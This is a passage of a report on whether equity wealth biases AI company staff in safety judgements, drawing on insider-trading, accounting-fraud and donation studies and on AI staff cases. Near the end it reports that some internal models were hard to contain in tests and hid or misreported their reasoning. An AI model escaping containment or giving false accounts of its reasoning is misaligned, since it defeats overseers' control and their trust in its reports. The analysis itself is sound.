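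The studies also measure financial strain much better than great wealth. Someone whose wealth falls from $44 million to $34 million can still pay a mortgage, borrow cheaply and retire. They don't have the advisers' trouble borrowing or the nurse practitioners' dependence on their homes. If strain explains the results, the richest AI staff should be largely immune to this kind of pressure, though they may still want the extra $10 million for other reasons, such as status or plans to give it away.

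Newer staff with large mortgages are more exposed. If the share price halves, they are in much the same position as a doctor whose house lost value in 2008, except that the next release could also help the shares recover. Erel and colleagues advise employers to watch professional conduct more closely during downturns. Doctors who share an office usually live in different neighbourhoods, so their houses don't all lose value together, but a fall in an AI company's share price would put simultaneous pressure on the evaluators, their managers and the colleagues who check their work.

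## Wealthy executives in trading and accounting records

Senior executives resemble AI staff more closely than doctors do, because many are very rich and have much of their money in the company whose affairs they judge. They also leave records that researchers can check. Directors and senior managers of a listed company, known as insiders, generally have to report when they buy or sell its shares. Their companies publish accounts, which regulators sometimes find to be false.

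An insider often hears bad news before the public does. By selling first, the insider avoids a loss and passes it to the buyer. If wealth protects people from this temptation, rich insiders should give in to it less often than less wealthy ones.

### Swedish insiders and their sales

Researchers can rarely see how rich an insider is, but Swedish archives hold data on individual wealth and income. Kallunki and colleagues (2018), in *Do an insider's wealth and income matter…*, matched these data to insiders' reported trades and divided the insiders into three groups. On average, the middle group had 26 times the wealth and 2.5 times the income of the lowest group, and the top group had 46 times the wealth and 7 times the income.

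In the month after a sale by someone in the least wealthy group, the company's shares did on average 1.70% worse than the market. After sales by wealthier insiders, the shares did not do clearly worse than the market. The less wealthy insiders also sold more when the coming fall was larger. These patterns remained after the researchers allowed for other reasons to sell, such as taxes and a need for cash.

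Most of these sales carried little legal risk. As Kallunki explains, the information behind them does not usually count as material in law, so the main danger for the insider is bad publicity. A simplified version of the choice is that an insider sells early if

G / w^γ > C

where G is the loss avoided, w is the insider's wealth and C is the harm to their reputation, measured in utility. Someone who sells $100,000 of shares before a 1.70% fall saves $1,700. At γ = 1, an insider with 46 times the wealth would have to save about $78,000 to benefit as much, and at γ = 2, about $3.6 million. If C is the same for both, the richer insider has much less reason to sell.

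This is the best evidence so far that wealth itself restrains people. The researchers also found that, among the less wealthy insiders, those with criminal convictions were especially likely to sell before a fall. They saw no such pattern among the wealthy, so wealth may restrain even people who are willing to take risks.

However, insiders at every level of wealth bought shares before prices rose. Kallunki's explanation is that a well-timed purchase attracts much less criticism than a well-timed sale. If so, the rich insiders still wanted the money but were less willing to risk their reputations for it. An AI evaluator who approves a release that most colleagues want is in the buyer's position, since nobody will criticise the decision at the time. Purchases are weaker evidence than sales, though, because an executive who is sincerely confident about the company will also buy its shares.

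The sums were probably small too. Cziraki and Gider (2019), in *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading*, estimated that the median insider earned only $464 a year by trading better than the market. Turning down a few hundred or a few thousand dollars is an easy test for a rich person. For AI staff, whose wealth is mostly the shares themselves, the amount at stake (G) rises with wealth (w).

### Wealth or scrutiny

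Many companies ban insiders from trading during blackout periods. *Corporate insiders’ personal characteristics and insider trading* (2019), a study from Finland by Jenni Kallunki, who also worked on the Swedish study, found that less wealthy insiders avoided significant losses by selling during these periods. Their sales predicted disappointing earnings. Breaking an employer's rule is closer to misconduct than a legal sale is, so this result suggests that the Swedish pattern extends beyond harmless trades.

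Rich insiders may also behave better because more people watch them. In Norway, top executives and directors have to publish their trades promptly, but the managers just below them do not. Hans Hvide and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found that these lower-level managers beat the market by more than 1% a month on average trading their own company's shares, according to Science Norway's *Researchers uncover insider trading on the Oslo Stock Exchange*. The top executives earned no unusual returns. The lower-level managers did no better than other investors when they bought shares in other companies, so skill doesn't explain their success.

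The managers were probably less wealthy than the people above them, but they were also less visible, so the comparison can't separate the effects of wealth and visibility. Espen Eckbo, a finance professor, objected that the study measured the shares' performance over a fixed period. Insiders often keep shares much longer, so a purchase that looks profitable after a month may not make money in the end. This objection applies less to a sale before a fall, because the seller has avoided the loss unless they buy back in.

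If visibility is what matters, wealth will protect AI staff from bias only in decisions that other people can see. Much of an evaluator's work is even less visible than the Norwegian managers' trades.

### American indictments

In *Do they do it for the money?*, Bhattacharya and Marshall (2012) studied all the top executives indicted in the United States for illegal insider trading between 1989 and 2002, and found that the indictments were concentrated among the richer executives. This contradicts the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, which holds that people break the law when they expect to gain more than they lose. Under that theory, poorer executives should commit more of these crimes, because an extra dollar means more to them and they have less future pay to lose if they are caught.

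Bhattacharya and Marshall tested whether richer executives were more likely to commit the crime because they had better opportunities. They looked at executives who had traded on news of a coming merger, and used the rise in the share price over the 30 days before the announcement to measure how much each could have gained. The richer ones were still more likely to commit the crime. The result also held after they adjusted for the executive's age and the company's size, industry and growth prospects.

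Bhattacharya and Marshall mention famous people who seem to have risked a lot for little. Regulators accused Martha Stewart, the businesswoman and television host, of illegally avoiding a loss of $45,673, which was 0.007% of her $650 million fortune. They accused Mark Cuban, an investor worth $1.3 billion, of illegally avoiding a loss of $750,000, though a jury later cleared him. These cases are not very informative, because neither person ran the company whose shares they sold, and a rich person's trial gets far more attention than a middle manager's.

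Bhattacharya and Marshall conclude that the financial motive for insider trading is weak, if it exists at all. In an interview for Andrews's *Inside Insider Trading*, Bhattacharya guessed that senior executives are overconfident and think they can get away with it.

Ribstein (2011), in *Why do insiders trade illegally?*, suggested more simply that some people are rich because they want money more than others do, and that they go on wanting it after they have it. Munger (2011), in a blog post also titled *Do they do it for the money?*, added that they may also like risk more. If 100 people take big gambles in their careers and five succeed, those five appear in the data as rich executives and the other 95 don't appear at all. If these explanations are right, rich and poor executives have different tastes, so comparing them shows little about how money changes any one person.

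This criticism is relevant to AI staff because many early employees became rich by accepting shares in a risky young company, and may therefore have had an unusual taste for risk. But they could have accepted the shares for the sake of the mission, without caring much about money. People who joined once the shares were obviously valuable are harder to distinguish from ordinary ambitious executives.

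### How far the two results fit together

The Swedish and American studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People | Insiders of listed companies | Top executives, some of them indicted |
| Measure of riches | Wealth and income | Pay |
| Conduct | Reported sales before price falls | Illegal trades |
| Legal risk | Low | High, including prison |
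| How cases entered the data | Insiders reported their trades | Prosecutors brought charges |
| Who did it more | Less wealthy insiders | Richer executives |

According to Andrews's article, the guilty American executives had higher salaries. Salary is only a rough guide to wealth, since it doesn't account for debts or inheritances. But the wealthier Swedish insiders also earned much more than the others, so the difference between measuring salary and measuring wealth probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the American and Swedish results.

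The difference in legal risk explains more of it. In the Swedish researchers' model, wealth makes people less likely to trade on private information only if serious punishment is unlikely. If prison is a real possibility, even less wealthy people may decide the crime isn't worth the risk. The few who still commit it may misjudge that risk, and overconfidence could be at least as common among the rich as among the poor.

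Still, lawbreakers seem to weigh the risk to some extent. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2018) uses data from 530 investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. When expected penalties rose, illegal traders traded less aggressively and concentrated on more valuable tips.

Prosecutors also decide who appears in the American data. The SEC tends to investigate large or frequent trades, and rich people can afford larger ones. Henry Manne, a legal scholar who responded to Ribstein's post, argued that the regulator pursues whichever cases are easiest to prove, so its choices are weak evidence of where insider trading happens. Bhattacharya and Marshall tried to rule out the possibility that regulators target the rich. They used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect the outcome only through the cause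 under study. Their method depends on that assumption, which data can rarely confirm.

Both findings can also be true of different people. Very few executives are ever indicted, so most rich insiders could be more careful than their poorer colleagues while a small, reckless minority of them breaks the law. The Swedish study deserves more weight on the effect of wealth, because it measured wealth directly and didn't depend on prosecutors. The American study is mainly a reason to doubt that wealth makes anyone immune.

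### When most of the money is in one company

The proportion of their wealth that insiders hold in company stock may matter more than how wealthy they are. Kallunki, Nilsson and Hellström (2009), in *Why do insiders trade?*, measured this proportion using earlier Swedish data. On average, insiders avoided selling before bad earnings news. Among those who did sell, insiders with a higher proportion of their wealth in the company sold more, and their sales were among the best predictors of the stock's later performance.

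Some of these insiders had an innocent reason to sell, since keeping most of one's savings in a single company is risky. Kallunki, Nilsson and Hellström found that the wish to spread risk was one of the main motives for selling, and that taxes discouraged sales. This motive would make people with concentrated holdings sell more at all times, including before bad news, but it doesn't easily explain why their sales predicted later returns so well.

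The concentration of a person's wealth could matter more than the total because, at γ = 1, the utility they lose depends only on the percentage of their wealth they lose. Suppose one employee has $40 million, 90% of it in company shares, and another has $400,000, 10% of it in the shares. If the share price falls by 20%, the richer employee loses 18% of their wealth and the other loses 2%. The richer employee therefore loses about ten times as much utility, despite having a hundred times as much wealth.

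If γ is 1.26, as Layard and colleagues estimated, the richer employee still loses about three times as much as the poorer one. The two lose about the same amount at γ = 1.5, and the poorer one loses about nine times as much at γ = 2. Concentration therefore outweighs even a hundredfold difference in wealth only in the lower half of the plausible range for γ.

Many AI staff are rich, and wealth was associated with more restraint in the 2018 study. But their wealth is also concentrated, which was associated with less restraint in the 2009 study. Neither study reports results for people who are very rich and have nearly everything in one company, so the Swedish evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger for them.

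AI staff also have fewer ways to avoid a loss. A Swedish executive who expects bad news can sell, but an Anthropic employee cannot sell most of their shares during the lock-up and can protect their value only by preventing or delaying the news. For an evaluator, that could mean giving a worrying model the benefit of the doubt. Restrictions on selling stop insiders from cheating investors, but they also leave evaluators with a financial stake in the share price while they judge the model.

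### When taxes change

Changes in tax rates provide another test, like the falls in house prices that affected doctors. Nathan Goldman and Naim Bugra Ozel studied executives' trades around a 2003 American law that cut the top rate of income tax from 38.6% to 35%, a 2012 law that raised it to 39.6%, and increases in 12 states. An income tax rise makes executives poorer without making an inside tip more valuable, because trading profits are subject to capital gains tax instead.

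According to Knowledge at Wharton, executives' extra profits from well-timed sales at the median company fell by an average of $11,183 between three and nine months after the 2003 tax cut, about an eighth of each executive's gain in after-tax pay. After the 2012 tax rise, extra trading profits of $18,242 offset about 16% of a $115,746 loss in after-tax pay.

These executives were wealthy, since a tax rise of 4.6 percentage points that costs someone $115,746 implies a taxable income of about $2.5 million. They would have had no reason to trade more profitably after the tax rise if money had stopped mattering to them. Ozel suspects that fear of punishment kept them from recovering more of the tax.

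The study also gives some support to the view that wealth protects against bias, because lower-paid executives changed their trading more than higher-paid ones did. The timing could also be misleading, since the economy and the stock market changed after 2003 and 2012 for many reasons besides tax, although the 12 state tax increases make a coincidence less likely.

These findings suggest that rich people judge their income partly by what they had before, as prospect theory predicts. An AI employee whose shares have lost a third of their value may try to recover some of the loss even if they could retire on what is left.

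### How equity can reward false accounts

An executive can also raise the share price by making the company look healthier than it is. Reporting next year's sales early or underestimating future losses increases this year's profit. If investors believe the figures, the executive's shares rise in value. An overly favourable safety report on an AI model could have the same effect. In both cases, the price could collapse if the truth comes out.

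Bergstresser and Philippon (2005) found evidence that companies manipulated profits more when the chief executive's pay was more closely tied to the share price. The companies did this through discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates instead of cash received. In years when these accruals were high, chief executives exercised unusually large numbers of options, and they and other insiders sold many shares.

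Other researchers disagreed. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) reviewed ten earlier studies. Eight had linked equity to false accounts, but their findings differed on which kind of equity was responsible. Most of the ten had compared companies caught misreporting with similar companies that had not been caught. But chief executives with a lot of equity may run different kinds of companies, and those differences, rather than the equity, could cause the misreporting.

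Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker paired chief executives in similar positions at similar companies, where one had a larger equity incentive than the other. This produced 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005. They checked which companies later had to correct manipulated accounts, faced a shareholder lawsuit over their accounts, or drew an enforcement action from the SEC.

Companies whose chief executives had more equity were no more likely to have accounting problems, and if anything had slightly fewer. Equity may give executives a reason to protect the company's long-term value, which a scandal would damage. But the study counted every undetected fraud as honest accounting. And although it tests whether a larger stake leads to more misconduct, it can't test whether personal wealth reduces misconduct, because company filings don't show what executives own elsewhere.

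### Shares that reward risk

A later study, *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013), explains why the size of an executive's stake might be a poor guide to misconduct. False accounts usually raise the share price at first, but they also make a crash more likely. The study cites earlier research which found that companies lose 38% of their market value on average when the SEC takes action against them. An executive with many shares gains more if a lie succeeds but loses more if it fails, so a cautious executive may decide that lying isn't worth the risk.

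The 2013 study therefore used two measures of an executive's incentives:

- Delta is the change in the executive's wealth when the share price changes by a given percentage, usually 1%.
- Vega is the change in their wealth when the share price becomes more volatile.

Options can have a high vega because their owner gains if the price rises a lot but has little to lose if it falls. Executives with a high vega were more likely to misreport. Those with a high delta also appeared more likely to misreport in some tests, but this was because they tended to have a high vega too, and the link with delta disappeared when both measures were included. The link with vega also held within the same company over time, which makes it less likely that lasting differences between companies explain it.

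These findings imply that a new employee at an AI company can have a stronger financial reason to gamble than a richer colleague, despite having less at stake in total. Anthropic's employees had options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and the shares sold for $83 at the listing. If the price then fell by 38%, the value of such an option, if exercised immediately, would drop from about $80 to $49, so its owner has good reason to fear a scandal. A new employee with options to buy at $83 would lose only the hope of future gains.

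Wealth might also make people less cautious. A risk-averse executive avoids misreporting partly because a share price crash would hurt them, and losing the same amount hurts a rich person less. Someone who plans to donate the money may have even less reason to avoid the gamble. So even if wealth makes someone less eager to profit from a risky release, it can also make them less afraid of losing money on it.

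Researchers have not settled which feature of equity leads executives to misreport. Lee and Xu (2025), in *What Incentivises Managers to Engage in Financial Misreporting?*, separated the delta of shares from the delta of options. In their analysis, the delta of options predicted false accounts better than either vega or the delta of shares.

### Executives who misreport for personal gain

The mixed results may also arise because executives misreport for different reasons. In *Measuring Misreporting Incentives and Severity*, Cao, Jia and Zeng (2025) read the SEC's descriptions of its enforcement cases and sorted them into three types. In the first, top executives were pursuing personal wealth. In the second, they were responding to stock market pressure, such as investors' expectations about profits. The third involved subordinates whom management had failed to supervise. Combining these cases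 could hide a link between equity and misreporting that exists only in the first type.

Earlier versions of the research support this idea. Frankfurt School's *Incentive-based Compensation and Financial Misreporting* (2016) describes an analysis of cases from 2004 to 2013, which found that the false accounts had led to the chief executive being overpaid in about 34% of the companies. Among the misreporting companies, only these gave their chief executives stronger financial incentives than similar companies that had faced no enforcement action. *Equity Incentives and Financial Misreporting* (Zeng, Jia and Cao, 2020) likewise found that wealth-seeking cases were more common where the chief executive's delta was higher.

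Sorting cases by motive may exaggerate this link. When false accounts raise a share price, a chief executive with a lot of equity gains more than one with little, whatever their motives. Regulators are then more likely to mention the personal gain, and researchers are more likely to classify the case as wealth-seeking. Even so, the work is a useful correction to the 2010 result, because equity may have no visible effect on the average executive and still strongly influence those who care most about money.

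By the same reasoning, average commitment at an AI company matters less than the motives of the few people who control a release.

### Gifts timed before a fall

Rich executives also give shares to charity, and some seem to profit from the timing. In the United States, a donor can usually deduct the market value of donated shares from their taxable income. Suppose an executive pays tax at 40% and gives away shares worth $1 million just before they fall to $700,000. The deduction saves $400,000 in tax. If the executive had waited until after the fall, the deduction would have saved $280,000.

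In 2009, finance professor David Yermack reported that chairmen and chief executives timed large gifts to their own family foundations very well, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Problem with Insider Giving*. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun found a similar pattern in *Manipulative Games of Gifts by Corporate Executives*, with share prices rising by an abnormal 6% or so in the year before executives' gifts and falling by about 5% in the year after.

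Part of this pattern could be innocent. People often donate shares after a good year, when they feel generous and would owe a lot of tax if they sold. Some unusually high prices would also fall afterwards anyway. But donors can use inside knowledge to choose the date, delay bad news until the gift is complete, or backdate the paperwork.

*Insider Giving* (Avci, Schipani and colleagues, 2021) extended the research to large shareholders, using data on American companies going back to 1986. These shareholders also gave away shares shortly before prices fell, which suggests that company insiders had passed them information. Some donors seem to have falsified the dates of their gifts. But prices usually changed little between the gift and its report, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Threat of Insider Giving*, so false dates can't be the main explanation.

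Donors face less scrutiny than sellers. When Yermack published his research, donors could report gifts much later than sales, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that no law forbade insider giving. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog disputes his claim about the law but accepts that the main rule against insider trading covers only purchases and sales.

These donors are rich and are giving money away, so they seem to have both of the protections that defenders claim for AI staff. Many of them still appear to have claimed a larger tax saving than they would have received by giving at a random time. The donor may not see a conflict, because a foundation that sells the shares promptly also gets more money for its cause. As in Wiltermuth's word puzzles, this provides a respectable excuse for acting on a selfish motive. Taxpayers and whoever buys the shares lose money.

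The comparison is limited because setting up a family foundation doesn't prove deep commitment to a cause, and a slightly inflated tax deduction does much less harm than releasing a dangerous AI model. Still, the gifts show that a decision can be both generous and self-interested. A promise to donate shares, such as the one Anthropic's cofounders have made, is therefore weak evidence that the shares no longer influence the donor.

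### Deliberate misconduct and sincere mistakes

Trading records are much better at revealing deliberate conduct than biased beliefs. An executive who sells just before bad news probably had an accurate view of the company and chose to profit from it at someone else's expense. An executive who has talked themselves into believing that the company is healthy will keep the shares and lose money with everyone else. In the records, this person looks the same as someone who judged the evidence fairly and was unlucky.

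Comparing executives' decisions for the company with their personal trades can sometimes expose a gap between their stated and actual beliefs. When a company buys back its own shares, investors often infer that management thinks the shares are cheap. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) reports that chief executives had their companies buy back shares when more of their own equity was vesting, and sold their own shares shortly afterwards. The companies' shares then did worse over the next two years. A chief executive who thought the shares were cheap would have had little reason to sell.

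Bankers' trades before the 2007–2008 financial crisis suggest that some of them also understood more than they admitted. In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, Peydró, Akin and Marin found that banks whose five most senior executives had sold more shares before mid-2006 did worse in the crisis. These sales don't show what the executives who kept their shares believed, or whether their bonuses had encouraged those beliefs.

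The Swedish evidence that wealth protects judgement has the same problem. Richer insiders were less likely to act on bad news they had recognised, but the evidence can't show whether they were better at recognising bad news, which an AI evaluator has to do before acting on it.

Accounting cases come closer to showing how beliefs go wrong, because investigators can examine how the false figures arose. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman studied 49 companies that had faced SEC enforcement. About a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. The rest began with optimism that was not necessarily deliberate. When the expected profits did not come, executives had to admit the error or hide it with a larger misstatement, and some began to lie knowingly.

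An AI evaluator could follow the same path without intending to deceive anyone. They might sincerely give one model the benefit of the doubt, then see the same worrying behaviour more strongly in the next. Reporting it would mean admitting that the earlier approval was probably a mistake, after the company's product and share price have come to depend on that approval.

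## What AI staff did when money was at stake

This report uses these studies of doctors, advisers and executives as indirect evidence about AI staff. A few AI staff have themselves had to choose whether to give up money, sometimes billions of dollars. There are too few of these cases to average, and nearly all have more than one possible explanation, because people who give up money often get something else in return and people who take it often have other reasons too.

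### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to press reports, and he said it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

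In May, after journalists had published the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, so Kokotajlo kept his. In June, he and eight other current and former employees published an open letter. The labour-law blog OnLabor says the letter accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AI that matches people at almost everything.

Kokotajlo refused to sign before he could know that OpenAI would back down, so his case is good evidence that some AI staff will give up a lot of money for a conviction. But it supports only the part of the argument about mission motivation, because he was willing to do this without being rich. By his figures, his family had about $2 million and would have had about $300,000 left if OpenAI had not backed down. At γ = 1, that is a loss of 1.9 units of utility, more than seven times what an employee with $44 million loses when $10 million disappears.

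He gained a reputation for integrity, which helped his later career, but in April 2024 that benefit seemed unlikely to be worth the $1.7 million at stake. A bigger limitation is that he had already concluded that the company was behaving badly. His case is therefore evidence about how people act on their beliefs, and it leaves open whether equity had softened the beliefs of the colleagues who stayed.

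### Offers from Meta

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers for a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, though one group of them denied receiving $100 million. Anthropic lost very few people, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some of his staff wouldn't even talk to Meta.

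Two people who first refused offers from Meta later joined the company. Matt Deitke, a young researcher with his own start-up, reportedly turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He moved to Meta that October, on terms neither side published.

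Deitke seems to have changed his mind because of the money, although doubling an offer also signals how much an employer wants someone. The motives of those who kept refusing are less clear. Most already had equity in a company whose value was rising quickly. Anthropic's valuation grew about 24-fold between March 2025 and its listing in November 2026. Even if new share issues had diluted existing holdings by a third, an employee with $6 million of shares in March 2025 would have had nearly $100 million by the listing. Nobody could have counted on that in 2025, but people who believed in their company's prospects had a financial reason to stay as well as an idealistic one.

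Some who refused Meta's money may also have disliked Meta or preferred their current colleagues. Refusing did not reduce an employee's conflict of interest, because the employee still held shares in the company whose models they helped to judge.

### The letter to OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within five days.

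Many of the signatories had been waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after his return. Shares worth $3 million at the new price would have been worth about $1 million at the old one, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed.

Staff had other reasons to sign. The board explained very little, many employees liked Altman, and it was awkward to hold out while nearly everyone else signed. Microsoft had also promised them jobs at matching pay, so threatening to leave carried fairly little risk. More than nine in ten employees signed, and OpenAI had hired quickly that year, so many of those who signed must have had little equity to sell.

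The letter is weak evidence in either direction because almost everyone signed it, leaving few non-signers to compare with the signers. It would have been more informative if half the staff had signed and it were known how many shares each person owned.

One signatory, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. The incident seems to predate the letter, which would have given her a particular reason for doubt when she signed. She may have signed because she thought the company would otherwise collapse. Someone could fear that for the sake of the mission, their colleagues or their shares.

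### Greg Brockman's journal

The best record of what a senior AI figure privately wanted is the journal in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, weighed up the company's future. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued Brockman and Altman, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose, and his lawyers obtained the journal.

The founders were arguing over whether to give Musk control or raise money through a for-profit company without him. Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would wreck both the founders' freedom to decide for themselves and their financial prospects. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the entry to September 2017, while Local News Matters dates it to August 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018. That year is probably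 wrong, because the entry is about how to get away from Musk, who had left the board by then.

In November 2017, under a heading describing the founders' plan, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He also worried that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and changed course three months later, they would have lied.

Brockman was probably already a multimillionaire. He had been a senior early employee of Stripe, a payments company worth billions by 2017. OpenAI had first paid him with a $10 million stake in the firm that managed Altman's personal investments, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. His $1 billion target was therefore perhaps 100 times what he had. It was also fairly realistic, because a plan the founders discussed that autumn would have given him 11% of the new company, a stake worth $1 billion once the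 company reached about $9 billion.

By May 2026, Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and he had invested none of his own money, Newsday (2026) reported. *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (Park, 2026) put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September. Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given $29 billion of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit. Brockman conceded that he hadn't, and spoke of the "blood, sweat, and tears" that he and others had put into the company. Sherwood News reported that he also said he had asked Altman how to donate, and that Altman had promised to get back to him.

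The lawyer's question is close to a test of wealth saturation. At γ = 1, going from $10 million to $1 billion adds 4.6 units of utility, and going from there to $30 billion adds another 3.4. At γ = 2, the second step adds only about 1% as much utility as the first, so someone with that value could give away $29 billion and lose very little utility. Brockman kept the money, which fits γ = 1 better. But he may have been unable to sell so many shares, or he may want to choose the causes himself.

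In his defence, Brockman testified that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), accused Musk of picking snippets from the journal that mean something different in context. The trial did not settle the point, because the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

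A private journal entry is better evidence of what someone wants than a statement to a jury. This entry shows that a person can be rich, help to found a charity and still want a particular sum of money. It doesn't show that this wish determined any decision. OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were giving, so someone indifferent to wealth might also have chosen a for-profit company. The journal also concerns who would own the company, and contains no judgement of a model's safety.

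Brockman had also invested in Cerebras and CoreWeave, two suppliers of computing power, and testified that he took part in discussions of OpenAI's deals with them. He believed he had disclosed the stakes to a board member. Paying staff in cash instead of shares would not remove conflicts of this kind.

### A call to slow down, two months before the listing

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should pace the development of frontier models. Anthropic's head of alignment research shared it, commenting that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Amodei seemed to have a lot to lose, since his founder's shares were worth about $59 each at the last private price, or roughly $14 billion in total. If the essay had lowered the price by a tenth, he would have lost $1.4 billion.

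The listing went ahead in November at $83 a share, about 40% above that private price. Any damage the essay did was too small to spoil the sale, though nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

How much credit Amodei deserves depends on what he was offering to do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's registration filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also describes using AI to speed up AI research as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

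A slowdown that binds every company costs a shareholder much less than one that binds a single company, because the leaders keep their places and newcomers find it harder to catch up. It may even help a company that is losing ground. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had a difficult third quarter compared with OpenAI, although its revenue still grew 45% in three months. Losing ground is a weaker explanation for Altman's position, since OpenAI was doing better when he publicly endorsed its chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

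Someone could also want a joint slowdown for an honest reason, because they worry that stopping alone would let a careless rival take the lead. Since the honest reason and the profitable one both support the same policy, readers can't tell from the essay which one motivated its author. A long delay that Anthropic imposed on itself would be a better test. The company has mentioned one small example, saying it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

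### Staff who think their models are unsafe

Evidence about beliefs came two months later. On 24 November, five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

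Employees of both companies commonly have millions of dollars in shares, so these beliefs go against their financial interests. If owning shares reliably convinced employees that their company's products were safe, reports like this would be rare. The report is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the critics' case.

The report is weaker evidence that equity has no effect. Kunda argued that people can believe what they want to only if they can build a reasonable case for it, and it is hard to build a case that a model is safe when it has broken out of its test environment. Staff may have accepted the danger only once the evidence was overwhelming, and might have seen it a year earlier if they had owned no shares. The report covers only one moment, so it can't show such a delay.

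The sources also risked little by speaking, because they were anonymous. "Many" employees is an impression rather than a count. The policy that some of them favoured would cost far less than stopping training, and might not be very costly. A company could keep its best model for internal use and sell what the model produces, such as scientific results or specialised products for businesses, and its shares might hold up well.

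Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An employee who fears this and stays may be protecting their shares, but they may also think they do more good inside the company, or have no better place to go. Kokotajlo's choice was easier to interpret because he left and refused to sign.

### What Anthropic's founders have promised

A pledge to give shares away could protect against bias if it ensured that the person wouldn't keep the money. Amodei announced in January 2026 that Anthropic's seven cofounders would each give away 80% of their equity, together worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The registration filing repeats the pledges but describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts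 or recipients.

Such a public promise has some value even though it is revocable, because a founder who broke it would suffer for it. But there is some reason, based on past cases, to doubt that founders will keep these promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

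The founders still own their shares. Their lock-up can stop them from selling for up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180. They will own nearly their whole stake whenever they make a decision about a model during that time.

The pledge also lets the founders keep control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder keeps a say in those votes by holding on to 2% of the shares they had at the listing, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. This could reduce the conflict of interest, because a founder could give away 98% of those shares soon after the lock-up, keep about $400 million, and go on voting with much less to gain from the result. However, little in the current pledge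 requires anyone to do so.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, appoints most of Anthropic's directors, and the company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the outcome. This addresses the founders' conflict of interest more directly than a promise to donate does. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

### Staff donations and the company's match

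About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. The matching shares have no voting rights. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. The average match is about 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The pledges come to less than a tenth of what employees own.

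Many employees give shares through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Once the shares are in the fund, the charity owns them and the employee can't take them back. If an employee has only promised to give shares later, how binding the promise is depends on the agreement, and American courts differ in how readily they enforce promises to charities. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so much of the $23 billion has probably been promised but not yet given. If employees who back out would also lose the company's matching contribution, they have a reason to keep their promises.

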